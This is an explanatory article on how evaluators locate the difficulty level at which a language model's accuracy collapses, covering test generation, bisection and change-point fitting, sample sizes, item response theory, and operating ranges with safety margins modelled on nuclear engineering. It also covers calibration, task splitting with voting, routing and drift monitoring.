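An average score is enough to guide deployment only if users care about how many outputs are right, not which ones. Suppose a company uses a model to draft replies to 10,000 routine letters, and its staff read every draft before it goes out. If the letters resemble the test set, a score of 86% is enough to plan for about 1,400 rewrites. If the company wants to send the replies without reading them, it needs to know which letters the model will get wrong.

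## How can evaluators find a cliff before deployment?

Predicting which cases a model will get wrong starts with a guess about what makes a case hard. Suppose a company wants a model to read warehouse logs, in which each entry moves boxes of some product in or out, and report the final stock of every product. A log might be hard because it has many entries, covers many products or contains corrections to earlier entries. Each of these is a candidate difficulty axis, and an evaluator can search it for a cliff in five steps:

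1. Find out how far real logs extend along the axis.
2. Write a program that generates new logs at any level and calculates the right answers.
3. Vary only this axis and keep everything else the same.
4. Raise the difficulty in large jumps until the model fails, then narrow down where the drop lies.
5. Test levels around the drop closely enough to measure the collapse threshold and the transition width.

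The evaluator then repeats the search on the other axes.

### What makes a fair set of test cases?

Evaluators need new cases because published ones may be in the model's training data. A simple program can generate them. In Kutomanov's word-replacement test, six numbers define a task, and a program fills in random words and computes the correct text. Puzzles also need a unique solution, because a checker might otherwise mark a valid answer as wrong. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, rejects any puzzle without one.

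The checker needs testing too. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, wrote their own versions of 25 published checks for whether an answer follows an instruction. They compared these with the originals, found three bugs, and went back to using the originals.

An evaluator who has real cases but no generator for new ones can alter the real ones. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* derives its altered questions from maths problems with verified answers. Every difficulty level is therefore built from the same problems, so a drop in performance at the harder levels can't come from an unlucky choice of problems.

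Evaluators should define difficulty by something they can measure before any model attempts the case. *NOLLI* instead adjusts its puzzle settings until Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy is within a target range for "easy", "medium" or "hard". This helps keep the benchmark from becoming too easy, but it sets in advance how much Gemini's accuracy will fall from one tier to the next, so that fall is not evidence of a cliff.

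A log with more entries is also a longer text, so either the number of entries or the text length could cause a collapse. To separate these causes, the evaluator can pad the shorter logs with irrelevant notes until all logs have the same length. If the model still collapses at the same number of entries, text length isn't the cause.

Evaluators should use the same settings as the deployed system, including its tools and output limit. When Dai and Fan capped Claude Sonnet 4.6's output at 128 tokens, its counting limit appeared to be between 39 and 65 letters, because the model counted in prose until the reply was cut off. With 8,192 tokens, the limit was between 320 and 424. They also found that some provider errors looked to their software like successful but empty replies, which a careless evaluator would count as wrong answers.

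A service may not be running the model it advertises. Dai and Fan tested eight Claude models listed by a reseller. Those models normally have counting limits from 92 to 622, but all eight listings had limits of 460 to 480 and gave nearly identical wrong answers. The reseller later confirmed that a single model was behind them. A limit measured through one provider therefore needs at least a quick check before anyone relies on it through another.

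### Doubling, then bisecting

Suppose the warehouse logs can have up to 1,024 entries. Testing 20 logs at every possible length would take 20,480 runs. Doubling the length each time is much cheaper. The evaluator tests 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 entries, and the model gets at least half the logs right at every length up to 64 but fewer than half at 128. The evaluator then keeps testing the midpoint of the remaining gap:

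| Entries | At least half right? | The drop now lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | No | 64 and 96 |
| 80 | Yes | 80 and 96 |
| 88 | Yes | 88 and 96 |
| 92 | No | 88 and 92 |
| 90 | Yes | 90 and 92 |
| 91 | No | 90 and 91 |

This search takes 14 levels in all, or 280 runs. The number of runs rises slowly with the threshold. For a model that collapses at 900 entries, the same search would take 20 levels, or 400 runs.

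The last few steps of bisection are less precise than they look because the model succeeds about half the time close to the threshold, so the result of 20 runs is partly luck. At a level where the true success rate is 60%, the model gets fewer than half of 20 logs right about 13% of the time. When that happens, bisection discards the half of the gap that contains the threshold and doesn't search it again.

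It is safer to stop bisecting at a gap such as 88 to 96 and spend the remaining runs on levels spread around it. With 50 new logs at each of six levels, the results might look like this:

| Entries | 80 | 84 | 88 | 92 | 96 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 50 | 47 | 40 | 30 | 21 | 11 | 3 |

Success falls to 80% at 84 entries, to 50% at about 90 and to 20% between 96 and 97. The relative width is about 0.14, so this cliff is nearly as steep as the typical one in the counting test. The whole search, including the complete bisection, takes 580 runs, less than 3% of the runs in the exhaustive test.

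### How many runs are enough?

Twenty runs are enough to tell near-certain success from near-certain failure. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used 20 random problems per setting for tasks that people find easy but tedious. The models of the time failed all of these tasks once the settings were high enough.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of reliability. If a model succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 70% to 97%, so the result is consistent with a failure rate as high as 30% or as low as 3%.

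A model that passes every test run may still fail sometimes. If it fails 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 runs in a row, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. So 300 straight successes show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At the same confidence, 20 straight successes show only that it is below about 14%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

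These figures assume independent runs on cases like those the system will handle once deployed. Each run at a level should therefore use a different log. If the model always solves some logs and never solves others, 20 runs on one log would give a success rate of either 0% or 100%, when the rate for the level is somewhere in between.

Repeated runs are still useful when the model's sampling temperature is set to zero, which should make it choose the most probable token every time. Dai and Fan rescanned one model at temperature zero and found that its runs agreed no more often than those of models that sampled at random. Services that run models for many customers can introduce variation of their own.

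### Can one attempt at each level locate the limit?

Dai and Fan located each counting limit from a single attempt per length. For a threshold of around 90, this method needs fewer runs than bisection. It would take little more than 100 runs on the warehouse logs.

The method assumes that the model has one success rate up to some cut and a lower one beyond it. It tries every possible cut and keeps the one that makes the observed record most likely. If $c$ of the $n$ answers on one side of the cut are right, that side contributes

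$$c \ln\frac{c}{n} + (n-c)\ln\frac{n-c}{n}$$

to the log-likelihood, where a term with a count of zero is zero. Take an invented record of 20 lengths. The model is right up to length 12 except for a slip at 7, and wrong from 13 onward except for a lucky answer at 15.

| Cut after length | Right up to the cut | Right beyond it | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 14 | −9.6 |
| 12 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 8 | −6.5 |
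| 15 | 12 of 15 | 0 of 5 | −7.5 |
| No cut | 12 of 20 in total | – | −13.5 |

The best cut comes after length 12. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so the method tests whether the improvement is large enough using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter by half of $\ln n$. The cut and the second rate add two parameters, so the log-likelihood must improve by more than $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. Here it improves by 7.0, so the method accepts the cut. In Dai and Fan's data, the accepted cuts typically exceed the required improvement by about 40.

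The two rates must also lie on opposite sides of 50%. Without this rule, the method could report a limit where success drops only from 100% to 95%, because several hundred attempts are enough to detect such a change.

The first wrong answer is a much worse estimate of the limit. In the invented record, it comes at length 7, far too early. In 284 of Dai and Fan's 296 measurements, the model gave correct answers at some length beyond its first mistake. Where the first wrong answer falls also depends on how many lengths the evaluator tries, because each attempt is another chance of a slip. With a 1% chance of a slip at each length, a model with a limit of 300 would probably make its first mistake before length 70. When Dai and Fan used only every fifth attempt, the fitted limit moved by a median of 2 letters, while the first wrong answer came 12 letters later on average.

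The number of attempts needed to try every level grows in proportion to the limit, but evaluators can reduce it by spacing their tests more widely at greater lengths. To identify the reseller's models, Dai and Fan tried every length up to 60, every second one up to 200, every fifth up to 400 and every tenth up to 800, for a total of 210 attempts. Their measurements of all the commercial models cost about $200 in total.

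The fit treats every decline as a single step, so it doesn't measure how steep the drop is. Its uncertainty range had a median width of only four letters, but that range is for the position of the best cut in one scan. Measuring the width of the transition still requires repeated attempts around the limit.

### What if success doesn't fall steadily?

Bisection is reliable only if a model that fails at one level also fails at every higher level. GPT-5.2 did not meet this condition in Checker Jumping, where it had an isolated failure with 15 checkers of each colour. Doubling the number from 8 to 16 would have skipped that failure.

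A single test can also make a model's limit look higher than it is. In the algebra tests in *Beyond Accuracy*, GPT-4o mini had to add up many copies of the same number, such as 7 + 7 + 7. Its accuracy had already dropped with fewer copies, but it jumped back to 100% with 100 copies and then fell to zero. The study suggests that the model sometimes multiplies instead of adding. An evaluator who tested only 100 copies would look for the limit above 100 and miss the earlier drop.

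Random spot checks below the supposed limit can catch some failures that bisection misses. Suppose the evaluator tries 20 of the 64 levels that bisection treated as safe, once each. If the model always fails on six consecutive levels, the checks have a 91% chance of hitting at least one of them. For a single bad level, the chance is only 31%. Trying every level once is better when isolated failures would do serious harm and the range is small enough. Any level with a failure then needs more attempts, because one wrong answer may be a chance error.

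### Can item response theory speed up the search?

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, places test-takers and questions on a common scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ passes an item of difficulty $\beta$ is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 80% when ability is 1.39 higher, and 20% when it is 1.39 lower.

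Once evaluators know how difficult each test item is, they can choose the next item based on the model's earlier answers. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that this reduces the number of items by 90% while still measuring overall performance. It can also distinguish between models with identical accuracy. But overall ability on a benchmark is different from the difficulty level at which a model's performance collapses.

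Wang, Yu and Zhang's method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, comes closer to what evaluators need because it looks for items that a particular model passes about half the time. One use is testing how well models follow instructions. Each item combines one of 823 writing requests with up to three constraints, such as answering in a certain language or file format. A program can check all 83 types of constraint.

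To build the scale, Wang and colleagues generated 500 random items and tested nine reference models on them, with up to 40 attempts per model on each item. They kept the 183 items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. They stopped testing an item after 14 attempts per model if each model had either passed all 14 or failed all 14, which saved a third of the attempts. An evaluator scanning an axis can save runs the same way, by moving on quickly from levels where all the results are the same.

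For a new model, the method first uses these 183 items. If the model turns out to be stronger or weaker than all nine reference models, a search creates new items and gives each one a reward based on the observed pass rate $\hat{p}$:

$$r = 1 - 2\,|\hat{p} - 0.5|$$

An item scores 1 if the model passes it half the time, 0.4 if it passes 80% of the time, and 0 if it always passes. When an item is too easy, the search becomes more likely to try more constraints, and when an item is too hard, it becomes more likely to try fewer. Items with a pass rate $p$ near 50% are the most useful for estimating ability because the information from one attempt is proportional to $p(1-p)$. One attempt at an item with a 50% pass rate gives about as much information as 25 attempts at an item with a 99% pass rate.

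The search works reasonably well. Wang and colleagues ran it on each of the nine reference models and put the new items on the common scale. The average predicted pass rate ranged from 35% to 56% across the models, and stronger models received harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.97. For individual items, however, the predictions typically missed the observed pass rate by 16 to 29 percentage points. With 40 attempts, chance alone would account for about 8 points, so much of the error comes from the Rasch model itself.

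### Why the 50% point isn't enough

The Rasch model is poorly suited to measuring cliffs because it gives every model the same slope: a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% always takes a 2.77-unit rise in difficulty. In the counting test, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have similar limits, but GPT-5's accuracy falls from 80% to 20% over 9 letters and Sol's over 41. Difficulty would have to rise by the same 2.77 units over each range, so no single scale of difficulty fits both models. The two would look nearly identical under the Rasch model.

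More complex versions of the theory give each item its own slope. Wang and colleagues tried this and found that it predicted held-out instruction-following results less well than the simple version, perhaps because nine reference models are too few to estimate so many slopes. More data wouldn't solve the problem here, because the extra slopes belong to the items, so GPT-5 and Sol would still share them.

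Most deployments also need a pass rate higher than 50%. On the Rasch curve, the 99% point is 4.6 units below the 50% point, about twice the distance between the weakest and strongest of the nine reference models on instruction following. The reward does little to steer the search there, since an item with a 99% pass rate earns only 0.02. An estimate of the 99% point would therefore depend almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape.

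Dynamic Boundary Evaluation can help an evaluator find the difficult region quickly, but the evaluator still needs separate runs at the difficulty level the system will face in use. For instruction following, it may be more informative to simply measure performance as the number of constraints increases. The same study's validation data include 216 tasks with 1 to 10 constraints each, which can be used for this.

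### How much does the choice of axis matter?

A model can look strong on one axis and collapse early on another. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this with nine axes of difficulty in algebra, raising one at a time with the other eight at their lowest settings. A program generated the problems, and the algebra software SymPy checked each answer before any model saw the problem. The seven models are old by current standards and include GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. These are the results on four of the axes:

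| What increases | Range | Where the models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate products to add up, as in 3×2 + 6×5 | 2 to 200 | All seven collapsed between about 20 and 30 |
| Steps that each need the previous result | 1 to 12 | GPT-4o mini fell from 100% at 4 steps to 0% at 5, and all seven failed at 12 |
| Operations within each of two branches | 0 to 30 | Llama 3 8B fell to 17% at 3, where the other six still scored 100% |
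| Copies of the same number to add up | 5 to 300 | Llama 3 8B failed from 25, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% throughout |

Tests on axes other than the number of products show that Llama 3 8B was less capable than Qwen3 235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters. Someone who tested only that axis would conclude that the two models were equally capable.

The evidence doesn't establish that the shared collapse between 20 and 30 products is a hard limit of the transformer design, as the study claims. The study's explanation is that a model can't hold so many intermediate results at once, but the prompt told the models to work step by step, so they could write each product down. More products also make the expression and the final sum longer, which could contribute to the collapse. And since seven models fail at the same point, the cause may be a shared test setting, such as a limit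 on answer length.

The sample sizes are also doubtful. The study describes 50 problems at each level, but no whole number out of 50 gives the reported scores of 17% and 67%. Those scores would fit one and four correct answers out of six. Elsewhere the study mentions 50 problems per axis, which would mean about six per level on an axis with eight levels. A model that fails all six problems at a level could still have a true success rate of almost 40% there.

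The checker also accepted answers within 0.5% of the correct value, so a product of two 8-digit numbers could count as correct even if most of its digits were wrong. The digit limits from this study may therefore be too high for anyone who needs exact results. An evaluator could still reuse the design with more problems and an exact checker.

### Can failures suggest an axis?

The nine axes came from earlier research on how models fail at algebra. Such research may not exist for a new use, but automated tools can help by searching for failures and grouping them.

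*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such tool, which looks for failures in two ways. A broad search has a language model write questions on topics unlike those already covered. A local search makes small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name. The tool uses web search and a Python interpreter to help establish the right answers. It devotes more of its search to areas where earlier questions led to failures, but still tries neglected areas.

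It then groups the failures by both the question and the kind of error. To describe a group, it compares typical and borderline failures, each with the most similar question the model got right. These pairs are the most useful part for finding a cliff. If the warehouse model fails on a log with 12 corrections but succeeds on a similar one with 3, the number of corrections is an obvious axis to scan next.

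ProbeLLM started from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 38% of the resulting questions, GPT-4o mini 65% and Llama 3.1 8B 86%. These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in normal use, because the tool searches for questions they get wrong. Its groups also don't include a scale of difficulty, so they can't show a cliff without a further test.

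*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them. Its main data are the results of 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed and sorted them into 25 groups, most of which include tasks from more than one benchmark. A test of 50 tasks spread across these groups ranked a new model's weaknesses much as the full data did, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 tasks chosen at random. This comparison somewhat favours the method, because it ranks the same groups that were used to choose the tasks. With 500 tasks, other ways of choosing them did as well or better.

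Saban tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 363 combinations of a conversational skill and a conversation depth. All five passed a group of 42 tasks at depth 0 and failed a group of 162 tasks, mostly at depth 6. Results were mixed for the groups in between, at depths 2 to 3.

Conversation depth is therefore a good candidate for an axis, but the groups don't prove that depth causes the failures. The deep conversations may also contain harder requests. To find out, an evaluator could place the same request after zero to ten earlier exchanges, keeping the information needed to answer it the same. Reading some of the 162 failures first would also be sensible, because a faulty checker or an overly strict pass mark could make every model fail.

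### Where the search gets difficult

Axes can interact. The warehouse model might handle 90 entries when the log covers 5 products but only 40 when it covers 20. In *Beyond Accuracy*, longer numbers caused serious trouble in multiplication but not in addition. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, since nine axes with ten levels each give a billion combinations. Evaluators can instead repeat the search at a few values of the second axis. Four values would take about 1,120 runs at the earlier rate. The searches should cover the most demanding combination in real logs.

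Many tasks also have no automatic check. If a person needs half an hour to grade a report, 280 reports take 140 hours. A language model can grade them faster, but its mistakes may change the shape of the curve. If it wrongly accepts 30% of bad reports, the measured success rate will be about 34% when the true rate is 5%, and it will never fall to 20%. The grader may also get worse as the reports get longer. People therefore need to check a sample of its grades at several levels of difficulty, including levels beyond the suspected drop.

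Generated cases may be easier or harder than real ones with the same measured difficulty. Real warehouse logs contain abbreviations, typing errors and entries in the wrong order. After locating a drop with generated logs, the evaluator should test the model on real logs from both sides of the drop. If the model gets 95% of generated logs with 60 entries right but only 80% of real ones, the real logs are hard in some way the generator doesn't reproduce. Comparing the failed real logs with similar successful ones may reveal another axis of difficulty.

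Long tasks are expensive to repeat. If an agent needs two hours and $20 for each attempt, 280 runs take 560 hours and cost $5,600, and 300 runs to confirm a low failure rate would cost another $6,000. Starting each run halfway, with a correct record of the earlier steps, would be cheaper, but it could hide a cliff, since restarting this way removed most of the extra errors in Zhao's long calculation chains.

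## How can a deployed system stay below a known limit?

Nuclear engineers also deal with abrupt failures, which they call cliff edge effects. The 2022 glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a cliff edge effect as "severely abnormal conditions caused by an abrupt transition" from one state of a facility to another after a small change in a parameter or an input. For example, a flood slightly higher than the designers allowed for could disable many of a plant's systems at once. The term came into heavy use after the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011.

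IAEA standards require designers to leave a margin so that a small deviation doesn't take the plant over an edge. Under the agency's guidance, the margin has to cover uncertainty about both the conditions the plant will reach and where the edge lies. It should also allow for changes over the plant's lifetime. Designers don't always have to locate the edge, as long as they can show that the margin is adequate.

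This last point also applies to language models. A company whose warehouse logs never exceed 40 entries can test its model on logs of 60 entries and stop there, without needing to find out that the model collapses at 90.

Unlike a reactor's safe temperature, a model's limit can depend on how the prompt is written. Using a different separator between items can change the limit severalfold. Engineers also know from physics which quantities matter, such as temperature and pressure, whereas an evaluator has to guess what makes a task hard for a model and may miss something.

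### Setting an operating range

A system's operating range is the range of difficulty in which evaluators have tested it and its owner allows it to work. The following example returns to the warehouse logs, and all its figures are invented.

The first step is to choose the success rate that the use requires. Suppose a person can process a log for $4, an undetected error costs the company $80, and running the model costs almost nothing. Using the model then pays if its success rate $S$ satisfies

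$$S > 1 - \frac{4}{80} = 95\%$$

Next, the evaluator tests 300 new logs at each of several lengths. The 95% lower confidence limit is the lowest true success rate that is still plausible given the results.

| Entries | Correct out of 300 | Observed success | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 297 | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| 65 | 296 | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| 70 | 293 | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| 75 | 288 | 96.0% | 93.6% |

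At 75 entries the observed rate is above 95%, but the true rate could easily be below that, so the longest acceptable log has 70 entries. The evaluator should start with the shortest logs and stop at the first length that fails. This order keeps the overall risk of approving an unsuitable length at 5%, however many lengths the evaluator tries.

The margin is subtracted from that figure, and part of it allows for differences in wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on five rewordings of each task, written by GPT-4o. Some models were much more sensitive to rewording than others, even though most coped well with faults in their tools. Suppose that, in the same test on the warehouse prompt, the worst rewording lowers the collapse threshold by 12%.

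The other part covers variation between scans. If repeated scans of the warehouse model have a standard deviation of 4%, two standard deviations add another 8%. The variation can be larger. When Dai and Fan repeated complete scans of two models, starting from short rows, the standard deviations were 5% and 12% of the limit.

Taking 20% off 70 entries leaves 56, which the company might round down to 55. This calculation assumes that the 95% point moves in proportion to the collapse threshold. The evaluator can check that assumption by running another 300 logs at 55 entries with the worst rewording.

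A margin that allows for differences in wording and between repeat scans doesn't cover a different kind of input. Gemini 3.7 Flash's limit in *Give the Model a Finger* was about 150 dots, but on photographs with 61 to 80 objects, even the strongest models were right only about 20% of the time. That gap is too large for any reasonable margin, so the final test should use real logs.

### Does a model signal that it has passed its limit?

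Margins would matter less if models stopped, or at least expressed doubt, when a task was too hard. How much a model writes may be one sign that it has reached that point. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as puzzles grew, but only up to about the size at which accuracy collapsed. Beyond that size they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rameshkumar and colleagues saw a similar fall in output length in graph search as the lookahead increased.

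Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret this as a form of uncertainty management, in which the model puts less effort into problems it "predicts" it can't solve. For graph search, the explanation may be simpler. A model that overlooks an edge early has less of the graph left to explore, so it finishes sooner.

Token use would be a poor warning signal because it rises and then falls as puzzles get harder, so an easy puzzle and an impossibly hard one can produce the same count. An operator would need to know the puzzle's size to tell them apart, and could then compare that size directly with the measured limit.

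The sign is also missing on some tasks. On Rameshkumar and colleagues' proof questions, o3 used many tokens but still seemed to do no better than choosing a branch at random. GPT-4o also performed at chance level, with answers averaging fewer than ten tokens.

Beyond the limit, models often state wrong answers as fact. In the graph tests, they frequently reported that no path existed, although every graph had one. In Dai and Fan's counting test, models guessing round numbers sometimes failed to reply with a single number, as instructed. A program can easily detect a broken format, but it will miss every wrong answer in the correct format.

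Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Two separate properties determine whether its answer is useful. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination means that the model gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. Consider two invented models that each solve 80 out of 100 tasks:

| Model | Stated confidence | Tasks | Solved |
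|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| B | 95% | 80 | 76 |
| B | 20% | 20 | 4 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. With model B, the company can hand the 20 doubtful tasks to a person and expect 95% success on the rest. Model A's confidence gives the company no basis for choosing which tasks to hand over.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, but not on GAIA, which involves web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. On GAIA, it got worse in some of the newest models. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard summarizes the paper on its *Key Findings* page under the headline "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates", which omits the improvement in discrimination on τ-bench.

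The τ-bench result comes from only 26 tasks, so for a strong model it may depend on a handful of failures. GAIA has 165 tasks, and both calibration and discrimination were somewhat worse on its harder levels. This weakens the hope that confidence will reveal an abrupt collapse, though neither benchmark raises difficulty in small enough steps to show one. The agents also rated their confidence after finishing, which is too late to decide whether to give them the task.

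### Which remedies move the limit?

Splitting a long task into short ones can greatly raise the limit. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that gives each move of the Tower of Hanoi to a separate agent. Agents vote on the move until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of the others, and the system discards responses that show signs of trouble. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error.

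Voting is powerful because errors have to coincide to do harm. If each vote is correct with probability $p$, votes are independent and all wrong votes agree with each other, the correct answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If a model gets 99% of moves right, requiring a three-vote lead before accepting a move reduces errors to about one in a million moves. The model then has only a 34% chance of solving a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle without an error. Requiring a four-vote lead raises that chance to 99% and takes about four model calls per move.

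Voting can also hurt at positions the model usually gets wrong, like those GPT-5.2 failed on in Pushkin and Abbé's Checker Jumping test. By the formula, if the model is right 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead lowers that to 23%. Splitting the task without voting may not help at all, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at about 8 disks when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time.

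Some tasks are easier to divide than others. A 120-entry warehouse log can be split into three batches of 40, with a program adding up the results, as long as no entry corrects one in another batch. Dai and Fan give the example of a research hypothesis that has to account for every result so far, including the failures. That task is harder to divide because someone who has seen only some of the results can't write part of the hypothesis.

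Splitting also requires the system to save its state between steps. If each request contains only the current position, as in Pushkin and Abbé's tests, old reasoning can't mislead the model. But a wrong saved position still affects every later step. The saved value must also make sense on its own. The stock after entry 40 does, because the next step can start at entry 41, but a partial count of identical letters doesn't.

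Returning to a saved state after an error helps less often. In Wang and colleagues' 95 failed agent runs, restoring the agent's own state from just before the original fault would have been enough in 35. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. A saved state also helps only if something else detects the error.

When a task has exact rules, writing code can in practice remove the length limit, as it did when models wrote programs for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. A correct program handles 900 log entries as reliably as 9. Rameshkumar and colleagues point out that deduction from ordinary text is harder to program. The difficulty is turning the text into data, and an unusual abbreviation could make a program misread logs of any length. Such a mistake is easier to find in testing because it also appears in short logs.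 The program should read the original file, not a copy written out by the model.

### Which remedies only contain the problem?

Routing means measuring the difficulty of each input and sending it to a system that can handle it. In the warehouse, a program counts the entries in each log, gives logs with up to 55 entries to the model and sends longer ones elsewhere. This doesn't change the model's limit, but fewer inputs reach it. In the earlier comparison of benchmark and deployment, sending away the 40% of problems beyond the threshold would raise the model's success rate from 59% on all problems to 95% on the rest.

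This gain follows from arithmetic and depends on measuring difficulty correctly. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend conservative routing when inputs change, as well as abstaining and handing over to a person, but they offer this as engineering guidance without testing it in a trial.

Checking outputs detects failures after they happen, and the answers it accepts are least reliable where the model fails most often. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and catches 90% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds 98% of the time, only 0.2% of the accepted answers are wrong. Past the limit, where the model succeeds 5% of the time, about 66% of them are wrong. A checker can therefore replace an operating range only if it is nearly perfect, like the simulators that check puzzle solutions.

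For warehouse logs, a program could check that the opening stock plus boxes in, minus boxes out, equals the total final stock. This would catch an answer that is 100 boxes short, but not one that assigns 100 boxes to the wrong product.

A second language model can look for such mistakes, but it may have the same limit as the first. IAEA standards call for independent layers of protection so that the failure of one doesn't weaken the next. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running the same model tended to fail together. Giving the second model a shorter task, such as checking one product at a time, would probably be more useful than having it reread the whole log.

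Wang and colleagues had Claude judge which controls could have caught the faults in the 95 failed runs. An independent judge that examined the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74% of the faults, clear task terms set at the start 67%, and human review 33%. These are opinions about finished runs, and nobody has rerun the agents with the controls in place. In the actual runs, something flagged a problem only 31% of the time.

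Handing the task to a person after the model has attempted it has similar weaknesses. A reviewer who sees only a tidy stock list can't tell that it is 100 boxes short. For logs outside the operating range, it is safer to give a person the original log than the model's answer.

How much human involvement a system needs depends on what happens to its output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if someone approves its work, but unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately.

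### When does the limit need measuring again?

Pan and colleagues treat test results as evidence that goes out of date. Any change to the model, prompt, tools or retrieved documents calls for retesting the parts it affects. This includes upgrades, because a newer model can have a lower limit. Claude Opus 4.7's counting limit was about a quarter of Opus 4.6's.

A retest can skip the full search and run 300 new logs at 55 entries, which will show whether the existing range still meets the 95% standard. If it doesn't, the company can reduce the range straight away and look for the new limit afterwards.

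Some changes happen without notice, such as a provider replacing the model behind a service, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time. Suppose the company tests the system on 50 new logs of 55 entries each every week and investigates if four or more fail. If the true success rate is still 98%, this causes a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. A drop to 90% triggers the alarm in about three weeks in four, and a drop to 80% almost always triggers it.

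The inputs can also change while the system stays the same. Staff who find that the model works well may start giving it longer logs. These invented records show how that might look:

| Month | Median entries | 95th percentile | Logs above 55 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 22 | 47 | 2% |
| April | 23 | 55 | 5% |
| July | 24 | 66 | 9% |

The median hardly changes, while the share of logs outside the range more than quadruples. The company needs to record the length of every log before routing. If it keeps only the logs the model processed, none will exceed 55 entries and it won't see the drift.

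The system should also record other properties that might make a log hard, such as the number of products and corrections. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking how often people override the system, how often it abstains, and whether tool errors or unusually long runs are becoming more common. These counts should be recorded alongside the total number of logs, because 12 overrides in 100 logs is a much higher rate than 12 in 10,000. Breaking the counts down by log length would show whether failures are concentrated near the limit.

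### What if nobody can tell how hard a task is?

Counting log entries is easy, but the difficulty of many tasks isn't apparent in advance. In graph search, for example, a program measures the lookahead by running a search that also identifies the right next move, so it no longer needs the model for that move.

A system can sometimes use a rough upper bound instead of the real measure. The lookahead can't exceed the number of nodes in the graph, so a graph with 90 nodes must have a lookahead below a limit of 100. But this rule also rejects large graphs that would have been easy, and Rameshkumar and colleagues found that most pairs of nodes in large real graphs have a short lookahead.

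An operator can measure difficulty while an agent works by counting its steps, tool calls or tokens, and can stop any run that goes beyond the longest one tested. Wang and colleagues' annotations suggest that rules for stopping stalled runs could have applied to 40% of the failures. Stopping a run partway can also cause damage, so the agent should leave irreversible actions until the end where possible.

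When checking an answer is much easier than finding one, another option is to let the model try and then check its answer. For example, a program can verify a proposed path through a graph edge by edge, however hard the path was to find. But if the model answers that no path exists, the program has to do the search itself to confirm that.

These methods don't work for some tasks. There may be no way to measure how hard an open-ended research question is or to check the answer quickly, so an operator can't credibly promise to keep the system below its limit. A system should be used for such tasks only where a person can properly review the results or where mistakes do little harm.

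### Do margins waste capability?

A safety margin can waste money, because the warehouse model could probably handle logs of 56 to 70 entries most of the time. Suppose the company receives 400 such logs a month, and having people process them costs $1,600. If the model processed them with a 97% success rate, its errors would cost $960, so the margin wastes $640 a month.

Suppose someone edits the prompt and the model's success rate on these logs falls to 60%. Without the margin, errors would cost $12,800 that month, $11,200 more than paying people. On these figures, the margin is worth having if the chance of such a month is above about 5%. That threshold depends on how sharply the success rate falls. If the success rate fell only to 90%, errors would cost $3,200, and the margin would be worth having only if the chance of such a month were above about 29%.

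More precise measurement can reduce the margin a system needs below its limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets operators increase the power of some reactors by up to 2% after installing better instruments. As the NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* explains, operators calculate reactor power from feedwater flow, so a more precise flowmeter reduces the uncertainty that the safety analysis has to cover.

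The recovered capacity is dependable only if the measurement is accurate. In January 2004 the NRC approved an increase from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of thermal power at the Fort Calhoun plant. Before the plant used the increase, its owner learned that the flowmeter might not be accurate enough, and in May the owner asked to return to the old limit, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

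The warehouse company could raise its operating range from 55 entries to about 64 by keeping the wording of the prompt fixed, because it would no longer need the 12% allowance for rewording. But it would have to make sure that nobody edits the prompt without a retest.
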